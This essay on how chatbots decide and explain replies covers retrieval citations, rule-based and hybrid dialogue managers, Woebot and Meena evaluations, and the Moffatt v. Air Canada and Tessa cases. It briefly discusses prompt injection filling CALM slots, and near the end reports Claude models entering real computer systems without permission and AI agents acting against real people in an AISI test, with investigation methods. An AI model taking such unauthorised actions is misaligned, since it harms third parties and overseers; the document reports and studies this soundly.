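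The airline's investigator wants to know why the chatbot answered yes. The citation only identifies a passage that may have led to that answer. She could delete the refund passage and ask again, but Abbas and colleagues found that deletion is a weak test, since a model can often get the same content from another passage or from memory. Changing a detail is more revealing. If she replaces "90 days" with "75 days" and the chatbot then gives 75 days as the deadline, the deadline came from the refund passage.

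RAG also makes faults easier to correct, because the airline can rewrite a misleading page without retraining the network. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages in about 92% of the cases that Abbas and colleagues could classify. In the other 8% it answered from what it had learned in training, so after changing a page the airline still has to ask the question again and check the answer.

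## Explicit dialogue managers, with and without a language model

Rewriting a page changes the generator's input, but the neural network still determines whether the answer to the passenger is yes. The airline could instead use written rules to determine that answer, and a neural network only to interpret the question or word the reply. The part of a chatbot that tracks the conversation and selects its next action is called the *dialogue manager*.

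Wahde and Virgolin describe such chatbots with the *pipeline model*, which has three core stages. Language understanding works out what the user wants, the dialogue manager looks up facts and chooses an answer, and language generation puts the answer into words. A plain neural generator does all this in one network, so nobody can identify which part of it chose the answer.

### Written ways to decide

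The simplest dialogue managers, *finite-state* systems, ask fixed questions in a fixed order. The airline's system might ask whether the customer wants the bereavement fare, then whether she has already flown. Anyone could draw every possible conversation on a sheet of paper. But if the customer begins with "I flew home on Tuesday", the system will still ask whether she has flown.

*Slot-filling* systems are more flexible. The dialogue manager keeps a form with a slot for each fact it needs and a question that asks for that fact. GUS, a flight-booking program from 1977, worked this way. If a customer types "I want to book a flight to Paris on the 3rd of December", the program fills in the destination and the date together and asks only for what is missing. Developers can write *semantic grammars*, which group phrases by meaning, to recognise such sentences. One rule might list "under", "for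 less than" and "priced below" as ways to state a price limit. The form also helps an investigator, because it records how the program interpreted the customer's words.

Conversations that jump between subjects need a fuller record. *Information-state* systems keep track of the context, and many programs also label each message by its function, such as a command or a request for clarification. *Plan-based* systems add explicit goals and choose steps towards them, and some also reason about the user's goals. If a passenger asks such a program about the bereavement fare, it might infer that she wants money back and mention a refund she can still get.

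Wahde and Virgolin consider interpretability "arguably diminished" from the plan-based systems onwards, though they don't regard any of these systems as a complete black box. A reader can follow each rule but has to work out how goals, beliefs and plans combine.

With a learned policy, there may be no written rule to follow. A *Markov decision process* describes a conversation by its possible states, the program's possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each result. Training then finds a *policy*, which specifies the action to take in each state so as to earn the highest expected reward. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) also allows for uncertainty about what the user meant. It gives every state a probability and updates it after each message. If the state itself hasn't changed, the update is

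`new probability of a state = P(message given that state) × old probability / total over all states`

Suppose the airline's program answers the telephone and starts with even odds that a caller has flown. The line is bad, and the program transcribes her words as "after I have flown". The probability of this transcription is 0.8 if she is asking about a claim after the flight and 0.3 if she is asking about a claim before it. The probability that she has flown therefore rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 72.7%. If a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, answering "no" immediately has an expected score of 0.727 × 10 − 0.273 × 20, or about 1.8 points. The program instead asks whether she has flown, because the question loses only 1 point and settles the matter, which gives an expected score of 9.

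Every number in this example has a name, and a person can check the sum. But nobody wrote a rule for when to ask, so an investigator has to derive it from the probabilities and points. Real conversations have too many possible states for exact calculation, so developers use approximations, which make the reason for a particular action much harder to reconstruct.

### An agent that recites its own steps

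According to Wahde and Virgolin, older systems were readable mostly because they were written by hand and remained limited. Their five principles are meant to keep more complex systems readable too. *Interpretability* means that the operations in the decision stage are readable, and *inherent capability to explain* means that the program can output stored descriptions of those operations. *Independent data* means storing facts separately from procedures, so that a museum-guide chatbot can be reused at another museum by replacing its facts. *Interactive learning* lets a person teach the program through conversation. *Inquisitiveness* means that the program looks for ways to extend its knowledge but adopts them only if the person agrees.

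In their example about the second-largest city in France, the program sorts the cities in the wrong order. With four cities in the database, the published steps give this result:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| `FindAll(country=France, category=city)` | Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse |
| `SortAscending(population)` | Toulouse, Lyon, Marseille, Paris |
| `GetElement(2)` | Lyon |
| `ExtractValue(name)` | "Lyon" |

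The right answer is Marseille, but a test could easily miss this fault. With only three cities in the database, the second smallest is also the second largest, so the program would answer correctly. A reader can find the fault whatever the database contains, but only by comparing the steps with the question. Wahde and Virgolin left the error in the conference version of the paper, where it also appears in a sample lesson on finding the nth largest city.

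They suggest reusing the same sequence on a bus to answer "What is the second stop after this?", where ascending order is correct. If a developer corrected the order in the shared sequence for France, the bus would announce the second-to-last stop, so each use must be able to set its own sorting order.

*DAISY* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) applies the principles in a working dialogue manager. In its example, the user asks for the largest city, and DAISY correctly sorts the cities in descending order. If the user asks how it found the answer, DAISY lists the operations it carried out, beginning with "I retrieved all items in the city category". Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, explained its sum of 36 and 59 with steps that didn't appear in its attribution graph. DAISY's explanation is faithful as long as each description matches its operation, and the developer who writes the descriptions has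 to ensure this.

A user can teach DAISY a new task by saying "Let me teach you something" and giving the steps in set phrases. After a lesson about France, DAISY finds other countries in its data and asks whether the lesson applies to them. This saves a lot of work, but the user has to answer carefully. An airline employee might teach a similar program that customers can claim refunds after travel. If the program asked whether this applied to other kinds of claim and the employee hastily said yes, the result could be the false promise about bereavement fares.

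Wahde and Virgolin needed only 15 operations for the six kinds of question in their experiments, and they had already defined all 15 for the first three. They expect the number to grow very slowly as tasks are added, though six kinds of question are too few to establish that.

Their principles allow a black box to interpret the user's message or reword the reply, but not to make the decision. One of DAISY's failures shows that a misinterpretation alone can spoil the answer. DAISY recognises only the wordings it has learned, so they added a neural encoder to match other wordings to those. A user asked for an Indian restaurant in the north. The encoder matched this to a request for information about a named restaurant, and then matched the word "restaurant" to Restaurant Alimentum. DAISY replied that it was a moderately priced restaurant serving modern European food. When names had to match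 exactly, DAISY replied that it didn't understand.

DAISY's list of steps would show that it had looked up Restaurant Alimentum, so the user could see what had gone wrong, but not why the encoder made that match.

### A language model that writes commands

Newer hybrids use a large language model to interpret the conversation. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, CALM, from the chatbot company Rasa. The model translates the user's latest message into a few short commands. The dialogue manager checks these and updates its record of the conversation. It then follows a *flow*, a written procedure for one task, until it needs more information from the user. The replies come from templates.

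In simplified notation, the airline's flow might be:

```
bereavement_claim:
  description: claim the bereavement fare
  steps:
    - collect: has_flown
    - if: has_flown
      then: reply "No. Claims must reach us before departure."
      else: reply "Yes. Please fill in our claim form."
```

For the passenger's question, the model should write `StartFlow(bereavement_claim)` and `SetSlot(has_flown, true)`. The flow then answers no. The model may have learned another airline's policy in training, but this doesn't affect the reply, because the reply comes from the flow.

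The model can interpret messages that would be hard to cover with patterns. In one example, the program asks a customer whether she is travelling in economy class, and the model records her answer, "sadly", as a yes. If a customer types only "card", the model can write a command to clarify, and the program asks whether she wants to freeze, unfreeze or cancel her card.

Bocklisch and colleagues built one banking assistant with CALM and another with Rasa's older method, which assigns each message to one of a fixed list of *intents*. The CALM version, using GPT-4, passed 68 of 71 test conversations (95.8%), and the older version passed 34 (47.9%). The CALM version also needed fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 compared with 1,713.

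The developers had used these same tests to guide their work on both assistants, and the tests vary what customers do rather than how they phrase their requests. The results are therefore good evidence that CALM can handle corrections and interruptions, but they don't measure how often the model misinterprets unusual wording.

*ADL* (2025), which proposes another language for writing chatbots, also describes CALM as strictly following predefined logic. The flows do, but they act on information the model supplies. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that users can't override the written logic with *prompt injection* (typing instructions intended to manipulate the model) because the model's commands can't rewrite flows. But the commands can fill slots. In their money-transfer flow, the customer's final confirmation is a slot, so if the model mistakes a hesitant answer for a yes, the flow will send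 the money. The airline could reduce this risk by taking `has_flown` from its booking records.

The model also chooses which procedure to start. The passenger's question sounds like a request for information, so the model might write `KnowledgeAnswer` instead of starting the bereavement flow. That command searches a collection of documents. If developers have a language model write the answer from the results, the chatbot is using retrieval-augmented generation, and the false yes could come from the refund page. An investigator should therefore check the log for the model's command before reading the flow.

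In a chatbot with hundreds of tasks, the flows may not all fit into the model's input, so an embedding search first selects the most similar ones. Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among the top 20. But the assistant they describe has only 14 flows, all of which would fit in the top 20, so the result means little unless they measured it on a larger assistant.

### When no written flow fits

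*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, leaves more of the decision to the model. The model first writes a short label for the user's message, such as "ask about capabilities". If a developer has written a flow for that label, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the model chooses one, using the existing flows as examples. The model then words the reply. For example, if the developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets, the model should be able to generate a similar one for flights.

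Rebedea and colleagues call the rules in their toolkit interpretable, which is true of the flows that developers write. Steps that the model improvises are also readable, but they don't explain why the model chose them. The log therefore needs to show whether a developer or the model wrote each step.

They tested the labels and next steps on 231 banking questions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the expected label for 77% of them and the right next step for 83%. At least 6% of the questions therefore got the right next step after an unexpected label, so the log could contain an incorrect reason for the chatbot's decision even when the decision was right. When the model had only one example of each intent, the figures dropped to 50% and 63%. These are old models, and current ones should do much better. The method also took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as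 generating a reply directly.

Developers can also write flows that check a reply before the user sees it. One such flow uses a language model to check whether the source text supports the reply. If the model outputs "no", the flow replaces the reply with a statement that the chatbot doesn't know. In a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, the check was right about 80% of the time. The rule is easy to read, but it depends on a neural network's yes-or-no output, which comes without a reason.

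### Deciding by argument

A dialogue manager can also decide by comparing arguments. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) surveys programs that do this. Many of them store arguments in a graph where an arrow means that one argument attacks another. In the standard theory, a set of arguments is *admissible* if its members don't attack each other and, whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks it back.

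For the airline, the graph might contain three arguments:

- A: The passenger can claim, because she travelled to a funeral.
- B: She can't claim, because she has already flown. (This attacks A.)
- C: The deadline doesn't apply, because the airline's claims page was down before her flight. (This attacks B.)

If only A and B apply, no argument counters B, so the reply is no. If C also applies, A and C form an admissible set, and the reply is yes. The program can explain that the passenger travelled to a funeral and why it rejected the argument about the deadline. One chatbot in the survey, which answers questions about COVID-19 vaccines, gives such explanations on request. A flow's log records which branch the program took, but not the reasons against the alternative.

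Castagna and colleagues found no argumentation-based chatbot that generates its own text. Nearly all such chatbots retrieve stored replies. Some match the user's message to an argument by cosine similarity, which can misread the message, as DAISY's encoder did.

Many of these chatbots are designed to persuade, and most of those don't calculate which arguments are acceptable. Several choose the argument that best addresses the user's concerns. For example, such a chatbot might tell a user who worries about money that cycling saves money. That may be true, and it is a reason to cycle, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot chose that argument, which is that the user worries about money.

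Explanations may also help users less than developers hope. In a treasure-hunting game that the survey describes, people could question a robot about its reasons, but this didn't significantly improve the team's performance or the players' satisfaction.

### When the model misreads or rewords

Suppose the airline uses the bereavement flow with fixed templates, and a passenger who has already flown is still told that they qualify. The log contains `SetSlot(has_flown, false)`, so an investigator can quickly establish that the flow worked as written and the model misread the passenger. Explaining the misreading is as hard as explaining any other output of a neural generator, but testing for it is much easier. The investigator can try a thousand wordings and count the resulting commands with a simple program, whereas someone would have to interpret a thousand free-text answers.

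The airline can answer all five questions about what happens from the command onwards. The log records the steps, and an employee wrote the content. Within this flow, only a change to `has_flown` changes the answer. A regulator can read both possible replies, and the airline can correct either and run the flow to check it. Correcting how the model interprets a message is less predictable, because its input includes the flow descriptions as well as the conversation. A new flow about refunds might therefore change how it interprets questions about bereavement fares.

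The list of possible replies is complete only if the chatbot sends the templates unchanged. CALM has an optional rephraser, a language model that adapts the templates to the conversation. It might turn "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" into "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card". That is more helpful, but Bocklisch and colleagues warn that rephrasing may change the meaning. If "Claims must reach us before departure" became "Please send us your claim", the passenger would again get a false promise, even though the flow had selected the right template. An airline that logs both versions can at least see where the error arose.

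Templates can also help users notice when the chatbot has misunderstood them. In the money-transfer example, the program repeats the amount and the recipient before it sends the money. The airline's template could likewise say, "Yes. You haven't flown yet, so you can still claim." A passenger who has just landed would notice the mistake at once.

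## What inspectable chatbots give up in performance

Written flows and fixed templates keep the airline's chatbot from making false promises, but they also limit what it can talk about. Machine-learning researchers have long disputed whether interpretable systems must perform worse. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and Wahde and Virgolin extend that view to conversational systems.

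### The case that nothing has to be lost

Rudin's argument is strongest for structured data, that is, tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Some American courts have used a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin points to a short list of if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts re-arrest about as well. Similar results can be expected when many different models fit the same data almost equally well, because at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. A readable model also helps developers notice mistakes in the data, and correcting them can make the model more accurate.

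Wahde and Virgolin cite this kind of argument to support their claim that there is no fundamental reason to sacrifice performance. They add that a chatbot's primitives need only support its own task, not every possible computation. But they concede that it is "far from clear" whether systems built on their principles could match black boxes on current computers, whose graphics processors particularly suit neural networks.

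Rudin's argument applies to only part of a chatbot. A program that predicts re-arrest is given columns such as age and number of offences, but a chatbot has to work out from the passenger's sentence that she has already flown. Once it has recorded `has_flown = true`, deciding about the fare is easier than any of Rudin's examples. The hard parts are interpreting the message and, in open conversation, finding something worth saying.

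### Why open conversation resists rules

Suppose people could make any of 1,000 different remarks at each turn. Three turns would allow a billion conversations, far too many for anyone to write replies to. Patterns reduce this work because one pattern can match countless sentences, as ELIZA's `0 YOU 0 ME` does. But a reply that has to suit every message its pattern matches tends to be vague, like "Please go on", which is rarely wrong but conveys very little.

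*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a neural generator that Google trained on 40 billion words of social-media conversations. When a user said that cows were smart, Meena replied that they go to college, and that one had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard. The user asked whether horses go to Harvard too, and Meena answered, "Horses go to Hayvard." The researchers couldn't find this joke in the training data. An AIML author could have written the joke into a rule, but only by anticipating that someone would ask about horses.

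The researchers picked that conversation because it went well. In another, an earlier version of Meena told a user five times that it would love to go to Japan.

### Google's ratings of Meena and Mitsuku

Adiwardana and colleagues also compared Meena with existing chatbots. People chatted about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns, and five crowd workers then judged each of the chatbot's replies. They marked whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would suit dozens of other remarks. The final score is the average of the two percentages:

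`score = (% sensible + % specific) / 2`

Without the second question, vague replies would score well. In a separate test on fixed prompts, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural generator from Microsoft.

| Who replied | How the replies arise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 86% |
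| Meena, full version | Neural generator with added filters | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | Neural generator | 72% |
| Mitsuku | Written AIML patterns | 56% |
| Cleverbot | Stored text from earlier conversations | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Neural generator | 48% |
| XiaoIce | Mixed system, in Mandarin | 31% |

Mitsuku lost to Meena by 23 points but beat DialoGPT by 8, so in early 2020 a neural network didn't guarantee better conversation than written patterns. Mitsuku's replies made sense 72% of the time but were specific only 40% of the time, a weakness one would expect of broad patterns. A written rule that removed repetitive replies also helped Meena, raising its score from 74% to 79%.

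The comparison wasn't entirely fair. Google's researchers designed the measure and tested their own product with it, although they chose the measure before testing any chatbot. They used Mitsuku's free web version, not the version that had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots. Google volunteers chatted with Mitsuku, while crowd workers chatted with Meena. XiaoIce's test was worse because most of its testers shared one account, which muddled its record of the user. These flaws make XiaoIce's score nearly useless, but they probably don't explain the 23-point gap between Meena and Mitsuku.

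### ELIZA in a Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) compared ELIZA with much newer generators. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games played by students and online workers.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. With only a brief instruction to seem human, it won 36%. ELIZA won 23%, and GPT-4o, which also had only the brief instruction, won 21%. The difference between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 without the persona wasn't statistically reliable in either group of participants.

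Many judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." So ELIZA's results don't show that the 1966 program converses as well as GPT-4o. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge, reasoning or current events, and judges who thought a witness was human because it lacked knowledge were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen therefore describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. In their earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA did similarly well, winning 22% of the time, while GPT-4 won between 6% and 50% depending on its instructions.

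A few paragraphs of instructions describing a persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, whereas an ELIZA author would have to write a new script to make the program play a shy teenager.

### How much money explains

Defenders of readable systems can reply that nobody has spent as much on them as on neural generators. Google trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores, and later generators have used far more computation. Mitsuku's successors might be much better if companies had spent as much on written dialogue.

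This is a fair warning against treating the scores as the limit of what rules could do, but neural systems make better use of money than rule-based ones. Versions of Meena that predicted text better also had conversations that people rated higher, and prediction accounted for 93% of the variation in ratings. Google could therefore improve the chatbot by improving one automatically measured number. Somebody has to think of each addition to a set of written patterns, and any addition can break replies that worked before, as the new rank for "hi" did in ELIZA. Equal spending would probably have narrowed the gap in open conversation without closing it.

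### Two versions of Woebot

The psychologist Alison Darcy's company, which launched the scripted chatbot Woebot in 2017, raised US$123 million, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*. Woebot led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Trained classifiers helped to route users' messages, but people wrote every reply in advance.

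In 2023 the company compared this design with a partly generative one. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 160 adults to one of the two versions for two weeks. Both versions had the same limited set of exercises. In the generative version, OpenAI models produced text within the exercises, and filters checked what users typed and what the models wrote.

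| Measure | Generative version | Rules-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem described correctly | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

The generative version understood people better, but they weren't noticeably more satisfied with it. About two-thirds of participants in each group believed they had the generative version. In an account of the trial on its website, Woebot Health suggests that the rules-based version may have seemed empathetic because it asked users whether it had understood them. The company also reports that symptoms improved in both groups, with no difference between them.

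The trial was too small to establish that the versions were equally good. Individual satisfaction scores varied enough that the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for either version. It had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to Woebot. All the researchers worked for the company. The models they used were far weaker than today's, and the trial kept the generator inside a written structure, so it provides little evidence about how Woebot would compare with a language model that conducts the whole conversation.

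The gap between 98% and 69% may partly reflect how it was measured. Users judged whether the chatbot had described their problem correctly, and they may accept a generator's summary, which can repeat their own words, more readily than a category from a fixed list.

### Comparing separate trials

Other evidence comes from trials of a single kind of chatbot. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (2017) found that students who used the scripted Woebot for two weeks became significantly less depressed than students who received only information. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms among users of Therabot, a generative chatbot. These results don't show which design works better, because the trials differed in their participants and comparison groups.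 Therabot's researchers also warn that no generative chatbot is ready to work in mental health without supervision.

Reviews of such trials classify Woebot differently. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents in Mental Healthcare* (2026) calls it rule-based and describes the benefits of such chatbots as modest and their dialogue as inflexible. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026) classifies a Woebot trial as retrieval-based. Both labels are defensible, since Woebot followed written rules to select prewritten text. But if reviews assign the same trial to different families, their averages for each family aren't comparable.

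A Scientific American reporter who used Woebot and Wysa, a similar app, described the same inflexibility. The conversations felt "prescriptive and flat", although the prewritten replies also kept them from going badly off course.

### Why the Woebot app closed

Woebot Health retired the app on 30 June 2025. According to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) requirements for marketing authorization, not a market rejection of scripted chatbots. These requirements had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA then offered no guidance on how to test products based on language models, which added to the uncertainty. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that wouldn't need FDA approval.

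*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026) gives the market a larger role, attributing the closure to both regulatory uncertainty and a broader preference for more adaptive, generative systems. It also cites research in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, so users may prefer a kind of chatbot that isn't safer for them.

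Woebot's founder has an interest in blaming the regulator, and because the app charged no subscription, any approval process would have been harder to pay for. Still, in none of these accounts did Woebot close because its scripts failed to help people. Its readable scripts were not enough to make authorization affordable. Generative products haven't overcome that obstacle either. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* (2026), the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

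### The cost of writing and checking

Woebot's scripts took continual work. Woebot Health says its writers composed every line and clinicians reviewed it. For clinical programs, the company also rated how closely the conversations followed established treatment. CBS News describes weekly video meetings where the writers revised questions and answers before programmers turned them into code.

Neural generators shift much of this work to checking text. Wahde and Virgolin argue that developers save little work overall once they have to check huge amounts of training text for bias and offensive material. In practice, developers don't read it all. Google filtered Meena's training text automatically, then added another filter to catch offensive replies.

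Generated replies also need checking. After the Woebot trial, two staff members reviewed each of the 2,207 generated texts. None broke the company's rules, but one told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Each person received about 27 generated texts in two weeks, and at that rate a million users would receive 27 million. Clinicians can review a prewritten line once, however many people read it.

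Language models can now draft rules quickly, which weakens the objection that rules take too much work to write. A person still has to check the drafts and how the rules interact, or the airline will have a readable file that nobody has reviewed.

### Narrow tasks

Fluency matters less when people want a fact or a decision. Wahde and Virgolin note that many casual chatbots give different answers when someone repeats a question such as "Where were you born?" Such inconsistency is harmless in small talk, but a customer who asks about a direct flight to London needs a definite answer.

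Google's conversation score could even be higher for the wrong reply, and people's ratings during training can favor wrong replies too. A false "yes" that includes a deadline would probably count as both sensible and specific, while "I don't know" would probably count only as sensible, although it is the better answer if the chatbot has no reliable information.

For a narrow task, the airline should instead measure how many questions the chatbot can answer, how many it gets wrong, and whether it treats the same question the same way each time. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions. A pattern-based chatbot answers 800 of them, 8 wrongly, and passes the other 200 to staff at $5 each. A neural generator answers all 1,000 but gets 30 wrong. If a wrong answer costs c dollars on average, the totals are

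`pattern-based: 200 × 5 + 8 × c`

`neural generator: 30 × c`

The totals are equal when c is about $45. In this invented example, the neural generator is better for questions about where to find a check-in desk, and the pattern-based chatbot is better for promises about refunds worth hundreds of dollars. The calculation leaves out the cost of building each system. A more accurate generator or a smaller set of patterns would change the result.

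Consistency is also a drawback when a template is wrong, because every passenger whose question matches it gets the same wrong answer. A neural generator may mislead one passenger and correctly inform the next. The airline is more likely to notice the template's error, because passengers keep making the same complaint.

When there are few possible decisions, readable systems seem to lose performance mostly because they misunderstand the user. Rasa's banking assistant passed twice as many test conversations when a language model interpreted the messages, even though written flows still controlled what happened next. In the Woebot trial, too, the generative version's clearest advantage was in describing the user's problem. Steptoe describes a similar division of work in an FDA-cleared insulin app, where a language model talks with the patient and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under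 a plan set by the patient's doctor.

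## Who answers for a harmful reply, and what the law requires to be explained

Any kind of chatbot the airline chooses will give some wrong replies. Someone then has to find out how a wrong reply came about, and someone has to compensate the passenger. Compensating the passenger requires much less knowledge of the chatbot than investigating the reply does.

### What an investigator can establish

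Suppose a passenger complains in December about a yes she says an airline's chatbot gave her in March. The investigator first has to confirm that the chatbot sent it. The passenger's screenshot helps, but it could have been edited, so the investigator looks for the airline's own record of the conversation. If there is none, the investigator can only ask today's chatbot the same question, and the airline may have changed it since March.

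What else she can learn depends on how the chatbot works and on what the airline kept.

| Kind of chatbot | What she needs from March | What she can establish | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based | Rules, software version, earlier messages, any random choices | The rule that produced the yes, and often its author | Whether anyone checked the rule against the policy |
| Retrieval-based, matching by shared words | Stored text and scoring formula | Which stored question won, and each word's share of the score | What the employee who wrote the reply knew |
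| Retrieval-based, matching by embeddings | Stored text and the exact encoder | Which stored question won | Why the encoder rated it closest |
| Neural generator | Model version, complete input with hidden instructions and retrieved passages, random numbers | Whether the input reproduces the yes, how often it does so, and which changes prevent it | How training led to the yes |
| Written flow with a language model | Commands, flow, and the reply before and after rewording | Whether the flow or the model made the mistake | Why the model made it |

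Investigators can usually trace a pattern-based chatbot's harmful reply to a person. They may learn, for example, that an airline employee wrote the rule correctly, but nobody updated the file after the airline changed its policy in January. The chatbot's reply followed the rule and was wrong because of the missed update.

People chose the neural generator's model, wrote its instructions, selected its documents and decided how much to test it, although nobody wrote its "yes". Their emails and contracts may be more informative than the model's weights. If the airline tried 50 questions before launch and none concerned bereavement fares, that largely explains how a false "yes" reached a customer, though not why the network produced it.

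Many other passengers may also have had the same problem without complaining, so the investigator has to search the other conversations. Such a search can miss cases, even at a company with plenty of resources. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. The search found three, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

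### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A real passenger, Jake Moffatt, got much the same false answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares that day. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

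Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal and won.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, treats the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. A screenshot, the airline's own web page and some emails were enough to prove this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal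 member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot.

None of this required anyone to know how the chatbot produced its reply, and the decision notes that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The reply may well have been prewritten, though this is only a guess, based on the fact that the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT and that the airline spoke of updating the chatbot as one would update a page. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development of law that had previously focused on pre-programmed tools. If Air Canada's chatbot was also pre-programmed, the ruling extended that law even less.

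The ruling is a weak guide to harder cases. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms it never produced, and it didn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

A better-prepared company might argue that it had taken reasonable care, and how its chatbot produced replies could then matter. A false template that every customer saw for a year would be hard to defend. One false reply in 10,000 from an extensively tested neural generator might be easier to excuse. If courts accepted that excuse too readily, companies would face less legal risk from using the system that is harder to inspect.

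Courts could counter this by holding missing evidence against the party that should have provided it. Air Canada gave no figures for the bereavement fare, so the tribunal drew an "adverse inference" and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. A court could treat missing chatbot logs the same way, though this tribunal did not need to.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages. The decision lists every fare and tax, so a reader can check the sum and see that it is wrong. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, or $1,640.36 together, but the decision puts the total at $1,630.36. It also overstates one of the reduced fares by $10, so Moffatt should have received $20 more.

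### Tessa's new answers

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis designed it to give prewritten replies. The company Cass ran it, and the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it to the public. In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had recommended counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, and NEDA soon took Tessa offline.

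The head of Cass, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in an upgrade the year before, and that its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA's head, Liz Thompson, told NPR that nobody had told the association about the change and that it would not have approved it.

An investigator could make progress without examining the inside of a neural network. Tessa's designers had a list of approved replies, so the investigator could check it for the dieting advice. If the advice wasn't there, either someone had changed the script or something other than the script had written the reply. The vendor's record of changes would then show which had happened.

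A short program could have made the same comparison automatically from the start, checking each outgoing reply against the approved templates and holding back any that didn't match. Without such a check, NEDA could understand the scripted chatbot fully and still be wrong about the one on its website. Evidence from trials of the scripted version didn't cover the new answers.

Users saw NEDA's name, but Cass controlled the software. How the two should share the blame depends mainly on what the contract allowed and who told whom about the upgrade, neither of which concerns the network's internal workings.

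### Replaying the conversation with one thing changed

Rerunning the recorded conversation under different conditions is often the most useful way to explain a neural generator's reply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method after a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people who had no part in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The agents were carrying out long tasks, not answering customers, but the method would suit a chatbot too.

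Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, cut off the record of one run just before a key event. Agents on long tasks regularly replace the record of their earlier work with a summary, because the full record would not fit into their input. The investigators produced such a summary and added facts that the model could have discovered earlier.

They gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue its task or asked it direct questions about the situation. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses of the websites and computers the model tried to use. The investigators then classified the model's actions, answers and written reasoning, averaged the results over random combinations of edits, and repeated the experiment with other models.

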